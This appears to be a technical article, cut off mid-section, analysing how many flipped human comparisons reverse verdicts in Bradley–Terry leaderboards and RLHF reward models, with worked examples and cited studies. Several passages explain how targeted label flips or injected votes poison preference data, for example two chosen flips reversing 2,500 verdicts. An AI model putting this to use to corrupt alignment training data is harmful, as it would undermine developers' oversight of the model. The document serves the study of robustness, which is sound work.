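# How many flipped human comparisons it takes to change a learned reward's verdicts

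## How pairwise choices become a reward and its verdicts

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the version behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Forty contractors ranked a language model's outputs. The researchers trained a reward model on about 33,000 prompts to predict which output the contractors would prefer, then used its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning.

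Some choices in the dataset are mistakes, some may be malicious, and others reflect tastes that other labelers don't share. If reversing a handful of choices would change which of two answers the reward model ranks higher, that ranking deserves less trust than one that would survive hundreds of reversals. Calculating how many reversals it would take requires some statistics of ranking by paired comparison.

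### Why people compare answers instead of grading them

Developers could ask people to grade answers, say from 1 to 10, but graders do not share a scale. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) reports that even after careful training, the scale can vary substantially between participants, and from day to day for the same participant. Choosing between two answers requires no scale. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between short video clips. They found that in some domains people could compare clips more easily than give them numerical scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning. Their contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query.

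Asking people to compare two items directly can produce fewer errors than inferring the comparison from their grades. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) tested both methods on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, using seven tasks with 100 workers each. Half the design asked for numbers and half for comparisons, and the researchers converted the numbers into comparisons to measure the errors in both sets. Direct comparisons had the lower error in six tasks, including judging the areas of circles (6% against 17%) and the pitch of piano notes (20% against 29%), though the gap was small for counting spelling mistakes (40% against 42%). Workers also finished the comparison version faster in every task. The exception on error was judging advertising taglines, where comparisons did slightly worse (44% against 42%). Taglines have no true answer, so "error" there meant disagreement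 between workers. Judging a chatbot's prose is probably more like judging taglines than circles, so the case for using comparisons can't rest on accuracy alone.

The other part of that case is that comparisons are stable over time, and recent evidence for this is strong. Chatbot Arena, the public website introduced by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) in *Chatbot Arena*, shows visitors answers from two anonymous language models and asks them to vote for the better one, a tie, or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 of these votes, all on models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, when most of the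 votes came in. People's standards had risen, but their relative choices had stayed the same. Comparisons from different years can therefore be combined in one dataset, which is not true of grades.

A comparison label usually records only which answer won, not by how much, so a narrow preference and an overwhelming one look the same. Any estimate of how much better one answer is has to come from a statistical model.

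### From choices to scores

The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952; Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, survey its theory and uses. Every item has a score s, and the chance that item A beats item B depends only on the score gap, the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

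The logistic function σ turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%.

Nobody observes the scores, so analysts estimate them from the record of who won. Maximum likelihood selects the scores that make the recorded outcomes most probable, which means maximising

Σ log σ(s(winner) − s(loser))

with one term for each comparison. The fit also ranks items that never met. If A mostly beats C and C mostly beats B, then A's score ends up above B's.

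Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the gaps between them, so it doesn't change the probabilities. The data therefore determine only the gaps, and the overall level is a convention. Chatbot Arena set the level by assigning one model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a score of 1,114.

A finite fit also requires some upsets. The comparison graph has a point for each item and a link between any two items that someone has compared. Ford proved in 1957 that finite and unique scores exist exactly when, for every division of the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other. An item that wins every comparison violates this condition. Raising its score always improves the fit, so the score grows without limit unless the analyst adds a penalty on large values.

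The model also cannot represent cycles. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those majorities, but the fit will still rank the three items or tie them.

### A worked example: 550 votes to 450

Suppose people compare two answers, A and B, 1,000 times, and A wins 550 to 450. The sum above then has a single unknown, the gap d = s(A) − s(B):

550 log σ(d) + 450 log σ(−d)

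The likelihood peaks where σ(d) equals A's observed share of 0.55, which gives a gap between A's and B's scores of d = ln(550/450), or about 0.20. The sign of the gap determines the verdict, meaning which of the two items the fitted scores place higher. Here the gap is positive, so the verdict is A over B.

A comparison's label records which item won, and a flip reverses one label without changing the items. The flip count of a verdict is the smallest number of flips that reverses it after refitting the model. If A leads B by 550 wins to 450, flipping 50 of A's wins ties them at 500 each. One more flip makes it 499 to 501, and the refitted model ranks B higher. The flip count is therefore 51, or 5.1% of the labels. For two items, it is always half the winning margin, rounded down, plus one.

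All 51 flips must fall on votes for A. Flipping one of B's 450 wins adds to A's lead, and someone who reversed labels blindly would hit both kinds. The flip count is therefore a worst case, the number that a well-informed opponent would need. Results with the same gap can also have different flip counts. A 55 to 45 result over 100 comparisons gives the same gap of 0.20 but a flip count of only 6.

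Two other changes to the data come up often in the literature. A drop removes a comparison, and an injection adds one. In the example, they compare with flips as follows.

| Change to the data | Number needed to reverse the verdict | Tally afterwards, A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Flips of A's wins | 51 | 499 to 501 |
| Drops of A's wins | 101 | 449 to 450 |
| Injections of new wins for B | 101 | 550 to 551 |

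Flipping a vote from A to B has the same effect as dropping a vote for A and injecting one for B, so published counts of flips, drops and injections need converting before they can be compared. For example, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) count drops in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. They give every vote on a leaderboard a weight of 1, set the weights of a chosen few to 0, refit, and check whether the order has changed. Their test applies to existing votes and assumes no attacker. With two items, one flip is equivalent to two drops, but with more items this ratio is only a rough guide, because votes differ in how far they move the gap between two given items.

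### From scores to a reward model

A table of scores is useless for an answer that nobody has judged, and a language model in training produces new answers all the time. A reward model replaces the table with a function. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y), and the chance that people prefer one answer to another is again the logistic function of the gap. In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the function is often a language model with an extra output that yields a single number, usually read off at the end of the text. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average of

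−log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

over the dataset. This is the Bradley–Terry likelihood with its sign reversed. What has changed is the thing being fitted, which is now one set of weights that every answer shares.

When both answers in each comparison respond to the same prompt, scores can be shifted by a different amount for each prompt, because adding any f(x) that depends only on the prompt x leaves every gap in the data unchanged. The comparisons therefore determine verdicts between answers to the same prompt, but give no direct evidence on whether a poem written for one prompt scores higher than code written for another.

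Some developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model can also serve as the reward model. Their method, DPO, uses the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers and the same logistic loss, but replaces r(x, y) with β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. This implicit reward is high when training has made an answer much more likely than it was, so a DPO verdict favours the answer whose probability has grown by the larger factor, even if that answer is the less probable of the two. The labels enter the loss as before, so a flip means the same thing.

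### Where wrong-looking labels come from

With a gap of 0.20, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that B will win 45% of the time, so the 450 votes for B in the example are not all mistakes. A label can go against the verdict for different reasons.

One reason is random error. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people occasionally slip even when one clip is obviously better. Half of these random answers are right by luck, so the assumption implies a flip rate (the share of labels reversed) of 5%. People are also inconsistent when they are trying. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer 68% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% where the first preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight. The sample is very small, but we would expect this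 pattern if people choose partly at random when the options are close.

An adversary who wants B to win will make every false label favor B, whereas random errors fall on both sides and partly cancel. Huang and colleagues cite an attack study in which a few hundred injected votes, among 1.7 million, were enough to change the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking.

Labels also differ because people really disagree. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its questions had no unambiguous right answer, especially for pairs of similar texts. When the researchers labeled four-way choices themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time. The InstructGPT labelers agreed about 73% of the time when choosing between outputs. Reversing a minority's labels in such data would not correct any errors, since those people meant what they chose.

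The Bradley–Terry model does not distinguish between these cases. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive its formula by assuming that each annotator is perfectly consistent and that all the randomness comes from which annotator gets the question. One can derive the same formula from a single person whose judgment varies. A 550 to 450 split could come from either source, or from a 600 to 400 split in which an opponent flipped 50 of the majority's choices.

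### Leaderboards compare the same items, reward data mostly does not

Repeated votes on the same pair at least reveal when voters are split. Leaderboards collect many such votes. Arena (2026), formerly Chatbot Arena, listed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models on 22 November 2026, or about 43,000 votes per model, since each vote compares two models. The prompts differ from vote to vote, but the leaderboard ranks models, and the same models are compared repeatedly.

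The items in reward data are individual answers, and most pairs get one label from one person. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF project, most comparisons had a single labeler, and only 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. Some datasets have several labels per pair. MultiPref has four for each of its 10,461 pairs, but *ResponseRank* (2025) kept one of the four at random for training, to imitate how developers usually collect such data.

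Sun and colleagues note that recovering separate scores for N items from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, while reward data typically has only N/2 because each answer appears once. For 100,000 answers, that means 50,000 labels against a theoretical minimum of roughly a million. Ranking several outputs per prompt, as in the InstructGPT project, improves the ratio but still doesn't connect answers across prompts, so the comparison graph splits into thousands of small, disconnected groups.

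If each answer had its own free score, such data would be close to useless. On an island of two answers and one label, Ford's condition fails, the fitted gap is infinite, and a single flip reverses it. An answer outside the dataset would have no score. A reward model avoids these problems only because it uses the same weights for all the islands, so it scores a new answer by the text features it shares with answers people judged. The labels that determine a verdict on a new pair may therefore belong to other prompts, and flipping the only label on a training pair may not change the verdict on that pair.

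## What one flipped comparison does to the scores

Leaderboards and reward models are fitted by maximising the same logistic log-likelihood, so a flipped label changes it in the same way for both. The effect on the scores is easiest to work out when every item has its own score. A flip changes the slope of the log-likelihood by a fixed amount, and the rest of the data determines how far the scores must move to bring the slope back to zero.

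### A flip moves one win from one total to another

Suppose the current scores give A a probability p of beating B. If A wins, that comparison's term in the likelihood has slope 1 − p with respect to A's score and −(1 − p) with respect to B's. If B wins, the slopes are −p and p. A single expression covers both cases, and summing it over all comparisons gives the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per item:

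gradient = Σ (y − p) x

Here y is 1 if the first-named item won and 0 if it lost. The difference vector x has +1 in the first item's place, −1 in the second's and 0 everywhere else.

The gradient is zero at the fitted scores, so each item's actual number of wins equals the number the scores predict. The fit therefore depends only on how often each pair met and how many times each item won in total, not on which opponents it beat. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) gives this as one reason for using the model in sport, since the model extends the custom of ranking by wins to tournaments where competitors face different opponents.

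Flipping one of A's wins over B changes the outcome y from 1 to 0, so the comparison's contribution to the gradient changes from (1 − p)x to −px, a shift of −x. A's total falls by one and B's rises by one. Because p cancels out, the shift is the same whatever the current scores are. Flipping a win with a predicted probability of 88% changes the gradient as much as flipping one with a predicted probability of 50%.

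In some forms of preference training, flipping one comparison also shifts the gradient by the same amount at every stage of training. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves this for DPO when the model's log-probabilities, apart from the normalising constant, are linear in fixed features of the answers. The shift is then β times the difference between the two answers' features. The shift is also constant for a reward model that is linear in fixed features. In a general neural network, the shift still has an exact formula, but it depends on the current weights.

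### Why a drop does less than a flip

Dropping A's win over B removes its contribution, (1 − p)x. This shifts the gradient in the same direction as a flip, but only 1 − p times as far. Dropping the win has 0.12 times the effect of flipping it if the fit gave A an 88% chance of winning, and 0.88 times the effect if the fit gave A a 12% chance. This ratio is always below 1, so to first order (while the scores move only a little) flipping a comparison has at least as much effect as dropping it.

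The missing p comes from the win for B that a flip also adds. For the gap between A and B, the ordering holds exactly, not only to first order, because adding a win for B over A always lowers A's fitted lead over B.

Someone who can only drop comparisons should therefore look for upsets. Huang and colleagues found that removing two of the 57,477 votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset changed the top model. One of the two leading models had lost both votes, to opponents ranked 22nd and 45th.

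### How far the gap moves

After a flip, the gradient at the old scores is no longer zero. How far the scores must move to restore it depends on the curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the scores change. Chen (2023), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, writes the curvature matrix as

H = Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ

with one term per comparison. Dividing the gradient's shift by the curvature gives an estimate of the new scores, which is one step of Newton's method. If the flipped label recorded a win of K over L, the gap between A and B changes by about

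−x(A,B)ᵀ H⁻¹ x(K,L)

This number is the flip's influence on the gap. (H has an inverse only once the analyst fixes the overall level of the scores, for instance by making them sum to zero.)

With two items, the matrix is a single number. In the 550 to 450 example, the curvature is 1,000 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 247.5, so one flip should lower the gap by 1/247.5, or 0.0040. Refitting to 549 against 451 confirms this, lowering the gap from 0.2007 to 0.1966. Dividing the original gap by this predicted change per flip gives an estimate of 49.7 flips to reach a tie, close to the exact number of 50.

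### The comparison graph as an electrical network

With more items, H⁻¹ mixes every comparison in the dataset, so the effect of one flip is hard to see. It is easier to see if we treat each link in the comparison graph as a wire with conductance m·p(1 − p), where m is the number of comparisons between the two items and p is the probability that one beats the other. A hundred comparisons between equally matched items give a conductance of 25. If one item is an 88% favourite, a hundred comparisons give only about 10.5, because predictable results give less information about the exact gap between the items' scores.

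If one unit of current enters the network at A and leaves at B, the resulting voltages v satisfy Hv = x(A,B). The score changes from flipping a win of A over B satisfy the same equation with the opposite sign, so the flip changes each item's score by minus its voltage. The voltage difference between A and B is their effective resistance R, which is the resistance of the single wire that could replace the whole network between them. The flip therefore lowers A's score relative to B's by R.

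To first order, no other flip changes the gap between A and B more than flipping an A-over-B comparison. Because H is symmetric, a K-over-L flip affects the gap between A and B as much as an A-over-B flip affects the gap between K and L. That effect is the voltage difference between K and L when current runs from A to B. The voltage is highest at A, where the current enters, and lowest at B, where it leaves, so no other pair can have a larger difference. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, state this as the maximum principle and use it to bound estimation errors.

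The resistance R is also the variance of the estimated gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is exactly the curvature that the comparison contributes. The noise in the gradient therefore has covariance H. Multiplying that noise by H⁻¹ gives the noise in the scores, so the estimated gap has variance R. In experimental design, *Using graphs to find the best block designs* (2011) had already calculated the variance of the difference between two treatments from the resistance between them. For the Bradley–Terry model, Chen showed that, with enough data, errors in the fitted gaps come close to a theoretical minimum set by these resistances. Han and colleagues proved that a fitted gap is approximately normal with variance R on a wide range of well-connected graphs.

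Together these facts give a lower estimate of how many flips it takes to close a gap:

flips needed to tie A and B ≥ gap / R = gap / (standard error)², to first order

Readers can therefore make a rough estimate from a leaderboard that publishes gaps and their standard errors, provided the standard errors come from the Bradley–Terry likelihood. If votes from the same person tend to agree, or the model fits badly, the true uncertainty may be larger than √R, but the effect of a flip on the fitted scores is still R.

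The estimate can be well below the real number when A and B have rarely been compared with each other. Han and colleagues show that in a large, well-connected graph where no pair is compared more than once and every wire has conductance 1, the resistance between two items is close to the sum of the reciprocals of their numbers of comparisons. Comparisons between near-equals have conductance 1/4, so R is about four times that sum. If A and B each have 800 comparisons, R is about 0.01, and a gap of 0.1 gives an estimate of 10 flips. But A and B have at most one direct comparison to flip. Reversing one of A's wins over another item lowers the gap by only about half as much, because it takes a win from A without giving one to B, so the real number is about 20.

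### A three-item example

Suppose people compare three answers, A, B and C, 100 times per pair. A beats B 54–46, A beats C 70–30, and B beats C 68–32. The win totals are 124 for A, 114 for B and 62 for C.

When every pair is compared equally often, an item with a higher score has a higher expected number of wins, so the fitted scores rank items by total wins. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls this a familiar result for balanced schedules. Exact flip counts are therefore easy to find. Flipping five of A's wins over B brings both totals to 119, and a sixth puts B ahead by 120 to 118. Flipping A's wins over C lowers A's total without raising B's, so a tie takes ten flips and reversing the verdict takes eleven.

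The electrical calculation should give similar numbers. Fitting the model gives a gap of 0.140 between A and B, and predicts that A beats B 53.5% of the time, A beats C 70.5% and B beats C 67.5%. The conductances are:

- A–B: 100 × 0.535 × 0.465 = 24.9
- A–C: 100 × 0.705 × 0.295 = 20.8
- B–C: 100 × 0.675 × 0.325 = 21.9

The two wires through C are in series, so their resistances add to 1/20.8 + 1/21.9 = 0.094, a conductance of 10.7. That path is parallel to the direct wire, so the conductances add to 35.6, and R is 1/35.6, or 0.0281. Dividing the gap of 0.140 by R gives 5.0 flips to tie A and B, the same number we got from the totals. The standard error of the gap is √0.0281, or 0.17, which is larger than the gap.

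About 30% of the current from A to B flows through C, and this share gives the influence of the other labels. The table compares first-order influence with exact refitting for three kinds of label that favor A over B.

| Label changed | Chance the fit gave it | Fall in the A–B gap per flip | Predicted flips to tie | Actual flips to tie | Flips to reverse | Drops to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
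| A over B | 53.5% | 0.0281 | 5.0 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| A over C | 70.5% | 0.0144 | 9.7 | 10 | 11 | 28 |
| C over B | 32.5% | 0.0137 | 10.2 | 10 | 11 | 14 |

The last column shows how many comparisons must be dropped if none can be flipped. A's wins over C were expected, so dropping each one changes the scores little, and 28 drops are needed to match the effect of 11 flips. C's wins over B were upsets, so 14 drops are enough.

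The comparisons with C also make the verdict harder to reverse. The flip count would be 5 based on the direct 54–46 record alone, but A's slightly better record against C raises it to 6.

### Where the first-order estimate goes wrong

The estimate uses the original curvature, but the curvature changes as the scores move. The resulting error is small in close contests but large in lopsided ones, as an example with two items and 100 comparisons shows.

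| Result | Gap | Gap divided by R | Flips that tie them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 70 to 30 | 0.85 | 17.8 | 20 |
| 90 to 10 | 2.20 | 19.8 | 40 |
| 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 4.5 | 49 |

At 99 to 1, the conductance is below 1, so the formula predicts that each flip will lower the gap by about 1. The first flip lowers it by only 0.70, and each flip lowers it by only 0.04 once the two items are nearly level. For two items, the formula always underestimates the number of flips needed to change the verdict, which makes a lopsided verdict look more fragile than it is. With more items, the error can go either way, as the 9.7 and 10.2 in the three-item table show.

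Dropping a comparison introduces a further error, because it removes the comparison's share of the curvature, which the plain influence formula leaves in place. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) corrects for this in logistic regression by dividing the influence by 1 − h, where h is the comparison's leverage. For Bradley–Terry data, h is p(1 − p) times the effective resistance between the two items. An A–B comparison in the three-item example has a leverage of 0.007, so the correction is negligible. If only one comparison connects two items, directly or indirectly, its leverage approaches 1 and the corrected influence grows without limit. This fits the earlier finding that no finite scores exist for such a pair. A flip doesn't need this correction, because p(1 − p) is the same whichever item won.

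Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, provide some evidence on how often first-order predictions survive refitting. They trained ordinary text and loan classifiers using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. For each test case, they ranked the training labels by influence and selected the strongest until they estimated that reversing the selected labels would change the prediction. They then reversed those labels and retrained. The selected labels were often fewer than 2% of the training set, and reversing labels took fewer changes than removing examples, as the gradient argument suggests. But retraining changed the prediction for only 51% to 87% of the selected sets, depending on the dataset and the features. The estimate is good at finding influential labels but much less reliable for counting how many flips are needed, so a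 claim that a given set of flips reverses a verdict needs an exact refit.

The standard error also leaves out systematic error. Han and colleagues analyse two items that are never compared with each other but are each compared equally often with every other item. With 10,000 other items and 100 comparisons against each, their formula gives the fitted gap between the two items' scores a standard error of 0.003 and a systematic error of 0.0075. The systematic error is tiny compared with the true gap of 1.39 in their example, but a confidence interval based only on the standard error would usually miss the true gap.

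### Two groups joined by ten comparisons

Resistance depends on which pairs are compared as well as on the number of comparisons. In *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) studied graphs in which every linked pair has the same large number of comparisons. They proved that the relative error of the best possible estimate scales with the square root of the graph's resistance. Apart from logarithmic factors, their error bound stays constant as items are added to a two-dimensional grid or to a star, where every other item is linked to one central item. The bound grows with the square root of the number of items when the items form a line, or two dense clusters joined by a long chain.

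Verdicts can be fragile even when the connection between two groups of items is short. Suppose each group has 50 items, and people compare every pair within each group 1,000 times, always splitting 500 to 500. Only one pair connects the groups, K from the first and L from the second. People compare K and L ten times, and K wins 6–4.

Every item within a group gets the same score. The fit must match K's record of beating L in six of their ten comparisons, so the gap between the groups is ln(6/4), or 0.41. The fitted scores place all 50 items in the first group above all 50 in the second, which gives 2,500 verdicts. Flipping one K-over-L label makes the record 5–5 and ties the groups. Flipping a second makes it 4–6, so changing two of the 2,450,010 labels reverses all 2,500 verdicts. Dropping two K-over-L labels instead would tie the groups, and dropping three would reverse them.

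The other 2.45 million comparisons don't help because all the current between the groups in the network must pass through the K–L wire. That wire has a conductance of 10 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.4, so the resistance between an item in one group and an item in the other can't be below 1/2.4, or 0.42. Dividing the gap by that figure gives 0.97 flips to reach a tie, close to the exact answer of one. A million more comparisons inside the groups would lower only the internal resistances, which are already below 0.001, and would leave the flip count at two. Ten more comparisons between K and L with another 6–4 result would raise it to three.

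## Flips made at random: why many errors can leave a verdict standing

The two flips that reversed 2,500 verdicts both had to be among the ten comparisons between K and L. Tired or careless labelers don't choose which comparisons to get wrong, and most of their errors cancel out. It is easiest to calculate how many errors can occur without changing the verdict if every label flips with the same probability r, whichever item won.

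### The lead shrinks but keeps its sign

Suppose A truly beats B with probability p. The data can record a win for A in two ways: A won and the label stayed as it was, with probability p(1 − r), or B won and the label flipped, with probability (1 − p)r. Adding these gives the chance of a recorded win for A:

p′ = r + (1 − 2r)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2r)(p − ½). Flips therefore multiply A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2r, so the lead shrinks but stays positive as long as r is below one half. With enough comparisons between A and B, most labels will still favour A. At r = ½ each label is equally likely to favour A or B, and above that the majority favours B.

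But a smaller lead takes more data to detect, because the random variation in A's share of the wins is about as large as before and falls only with the square root of the number of comparisons. Offsetting the lost lead takes 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many comparisons, or 2.8 times as many at r = 0.2. If A's true chance of winning is 55%, 1,000 clean comparisons put B ahead about 0.07% of the time. With a flip rate of 0.2, B comes out ahead 2.9% of the time, and it takes about 2,800 comparisons to get back to 0.07%.

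*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) bounds the error of preference training for language models, under assumptions about how the answers' embeddings are spread. The bound holds when 1 − 2r is larger than a constant times √(log N / N), where N is the number of comparisons. Ignoring the logarithm, N must again grow as 1/(1 − 2r)² for the bound to hold.

### 200 random flips do less than 51 chosen ones

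An opponent could reverse the 550 to 450 verdict by flipping 51 of A's wins. If each label instead flips at random with probability 0.2, about 200 labels flip, on average 110 of A's wins and 90 of B's. On net, only 20 wins move from A to B, so the expected tally is 530 to 470. The standard deviation of A's total is √(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 12.6, so a tie is 2.4 standard deviations away. The verdict reverses about 0.9% of the time, counting a tie as half a reversal.

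| Flip rate | Share of the lead kept | Data needed, relative to clean labels | Expected tally, A to B | Chance that the verdict reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 1.6 times | 540 to 460 | 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.8 times | 530 to 470 | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 6.3 times | 520 to 480 | 8% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 25 times | 510 to 490 | 26% |
| 0.45 | 10% | 100 times | 505 to 495 | 38% |

This protection depends on the number of comparisons as well as on flips cancelling each other out. A 55 to 45 result has the same score gap as a larger sample split in the same proportion, but a flip rate of 0.2 reverses it about 23% of the time.

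### When part of the crowd answers in reverse

An analyst ranking many items often wants only the best few. *Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (Suh, Tan and Zhao, 2016) works out how many comparisons it takes to find them when a share η of the answers follows the Bradley–Terry model and the rest come from people who answer in reverse. These people reverse every answer they give rather than choosing which comparisons to corrupt, so the data look the same as data with random flips at rate 1 − η.

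Suppose there are n items, the compared pairs are chosen at random, and the analyst wants the top K. Finding them reliably takes a total number of comparisons on the order of

n log n / ((2η − 1)² Δ²)

Here Δ is the amount by which e^s for item K exceeds e^s for item K + 1, divided by the largest such value, where s is an item's score. Suh and colleagues proved that this many comparisons is enough and that no method can succeed with fewer, up to a constant factor.

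The honest share η must be above one half, and the amount of data needed rises steeply as η approaches that limit. Compared with an entirely honest crowd, the analyst needs 2.8 times as much data at η = 0.8 and 100 times as much at η = 0.55. These figures assume that the analyst knows η. If not, the method of Suh and colleagues estimates η first, and its guarantee requires on the order of n log² n / ((2η − 1)⁴ Δ⁴) comparisons. This raises the factor at η = 0.55 from 100 to 10,000, and Suh and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid the increase.

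People who answer at random do less harm than people who answer in reverse. The factor (2η − 1)² becomes η², so a crowd in which 20% answer at random needs only 1.6 times as much data as one in which nobody does.

### Random votes on a leaderboard

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) assigned random labels to a share of 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models and tracked the ranks of three models. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed 21st.

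Making 10% of votes random should shrink every lead by only about a tenth, but that can still move a model five places if it has five close neighbours. These three models also had few votes, appearing in less than 10% of the comparisons combined. Their moves look like chance, since Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random votes but rose five with 10%. The experiment shows that close verdicts in the middle of a leaderboard are fragile, but it doesn't suggest that random voting would put a weak model near the top.

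### Errors that do not cancel

A single flip rate for the whole dataset can hide errors that fall mostly on hard pairs. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, every verdict needs 1.6 times as much data. If they all fall on the hardest quarter of the pairs, the flip rate there is 40%, and those verdicts, which already have the smallest leads, need 25 times as much.

Sun and colleagues studied errors of this kind in more than 12,000 experimental setups. A strong reward model served as the labeler and picked the better answer with probability σ(β × gap). Varying β produced error rates from 5% to 38%, with most errors on close pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 40,000 of these labels, then measured the quality of the answer each picked from 500. Bradley–Terry reward models did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. At higher error rates,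 they lost more quality than classifiers that predict from one answer alone whether it won its comparison. Comparing answers to different prompts also helped, because those answers tended to differ more in quality, which reduced errors.

A labeler who is right with probability σ(β × gap) follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with every score multiplied by β, so enough data would still recover the correct order.

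One-sided errors are worse, because more data doesn't help. In the 550 to 450 example, if only A's wins can flip, a 10% chance of flipping makes the expected tally 495 to 505. That takes 55 flips on average, whereas 200 random flips usually leave the verdict unchanged.

Showing the two answers in random order can stop a labeler's bias toward the first position from favoring either answer. Suppose a labeler wrongly picks the first answer shown 20% of the time when the second is better, and makes no other mistakes. If the order is random, this labeler flips A's wins and B's wins equally often, at a rate of 10%. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a general version of this argument in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. Their theory leaves out errors that depend on the particular pair, and shuffling can't remove those. For example, a labeler who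 likes long answers will pick the longer one wherever it appears.

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random flips with flips that made shorter answers look better. At length-based flip rates of 20% and above, ordinary DPO outperformed Dr. DPO, a variant designed to withstand noisy labels.

### Uneven designs can reverse a verdict at a 1% flip rate

Even random flips can reverse a verdict that depends on indirect comparisons. Flips shrink large score gaps by a bigger factor than small ones. At a flip rate of 0.2, a gap of 0.2 shrinks to 0.12 and a gap of 4 to 1.32. The Bradley–Terry model requires gaps to add up along a chain of comparisons, and the unevenly shrunken gaps no longer do.

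For example, suppose there are four items and people compare only three pairs. A is 4 points above C. B is 1.9 above D, which is 1.9 above C, so B is 3.8 above C and A should rank above B by 0.2. Now suppose 20% of the labels flip, and there are so many comparisons that sampling error is negligible.

| Pair | True win rate | Win rate after flips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 98.2% | 78.9% | 1.32 |
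| B over D | 87.0% | 72.2% | 0.95 |
| D over C | 87.0% | 72.2% | 0.95 |

The fit puts B 1.91 above C and A 1.32 above C, so B ranks above A. A flip rate of 1% is enough to reverse this verdict, and more data would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

If every pair is compared equally often, the fitted order follows total wins. Random flips shrink every item's expected distance from the average total by the same factor, so the expected order stays the same. When some pairs are compared more often than others, an analyst who knows the flip rate r can still correct for the flips. Suh and colleagues replace each observed win rate Y with (Y − r)/(1 − 2r) before fitting, which restores 78.9% to 98.2% when r is 0.2.

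Reward models nearly always rely on indirect comparisons, so a similar condition applies to them. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) note in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that, when rewards are linear in fixed features, ordinary DPO learns the right direction if flips are unrelated to the features and the design is symmetric. Flips that depend on the features can make the learned direction wrong, even if they affect only a minority of the labels.

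### What random flips do to trained models

Many verdicts can change while accuracy on held-out comparisons barely moves. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports on reward models trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, with 0% to 50% of the labels swapped at random. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but 11% of preferences flipped, which suggests that nearly as many verdicts changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Some of these changes may come from retraining alone. The average score gap fell much faster than accuracy, halving when 16% of labels were swapped for a model based on DeBERTa and 33% for one based on Gemma-2-2B. The formula predicts 25% for close pairs and less for lopsided ones.

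*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tests reward models trained on seven-level ratings of how much better one answer is than another. Models trained with 25% of the ratings replaced by random ones performed about as well as models trained on clean data, and those trained with 50% replaced still learned something useful. Replacing half the ratings with random ones should halve the leads, as flipping 25% of them does.

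The next table shows how models trained with the ordinary logistic loss did in three other studies, including *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The figures are percentages, and a dash means the study gives no result.

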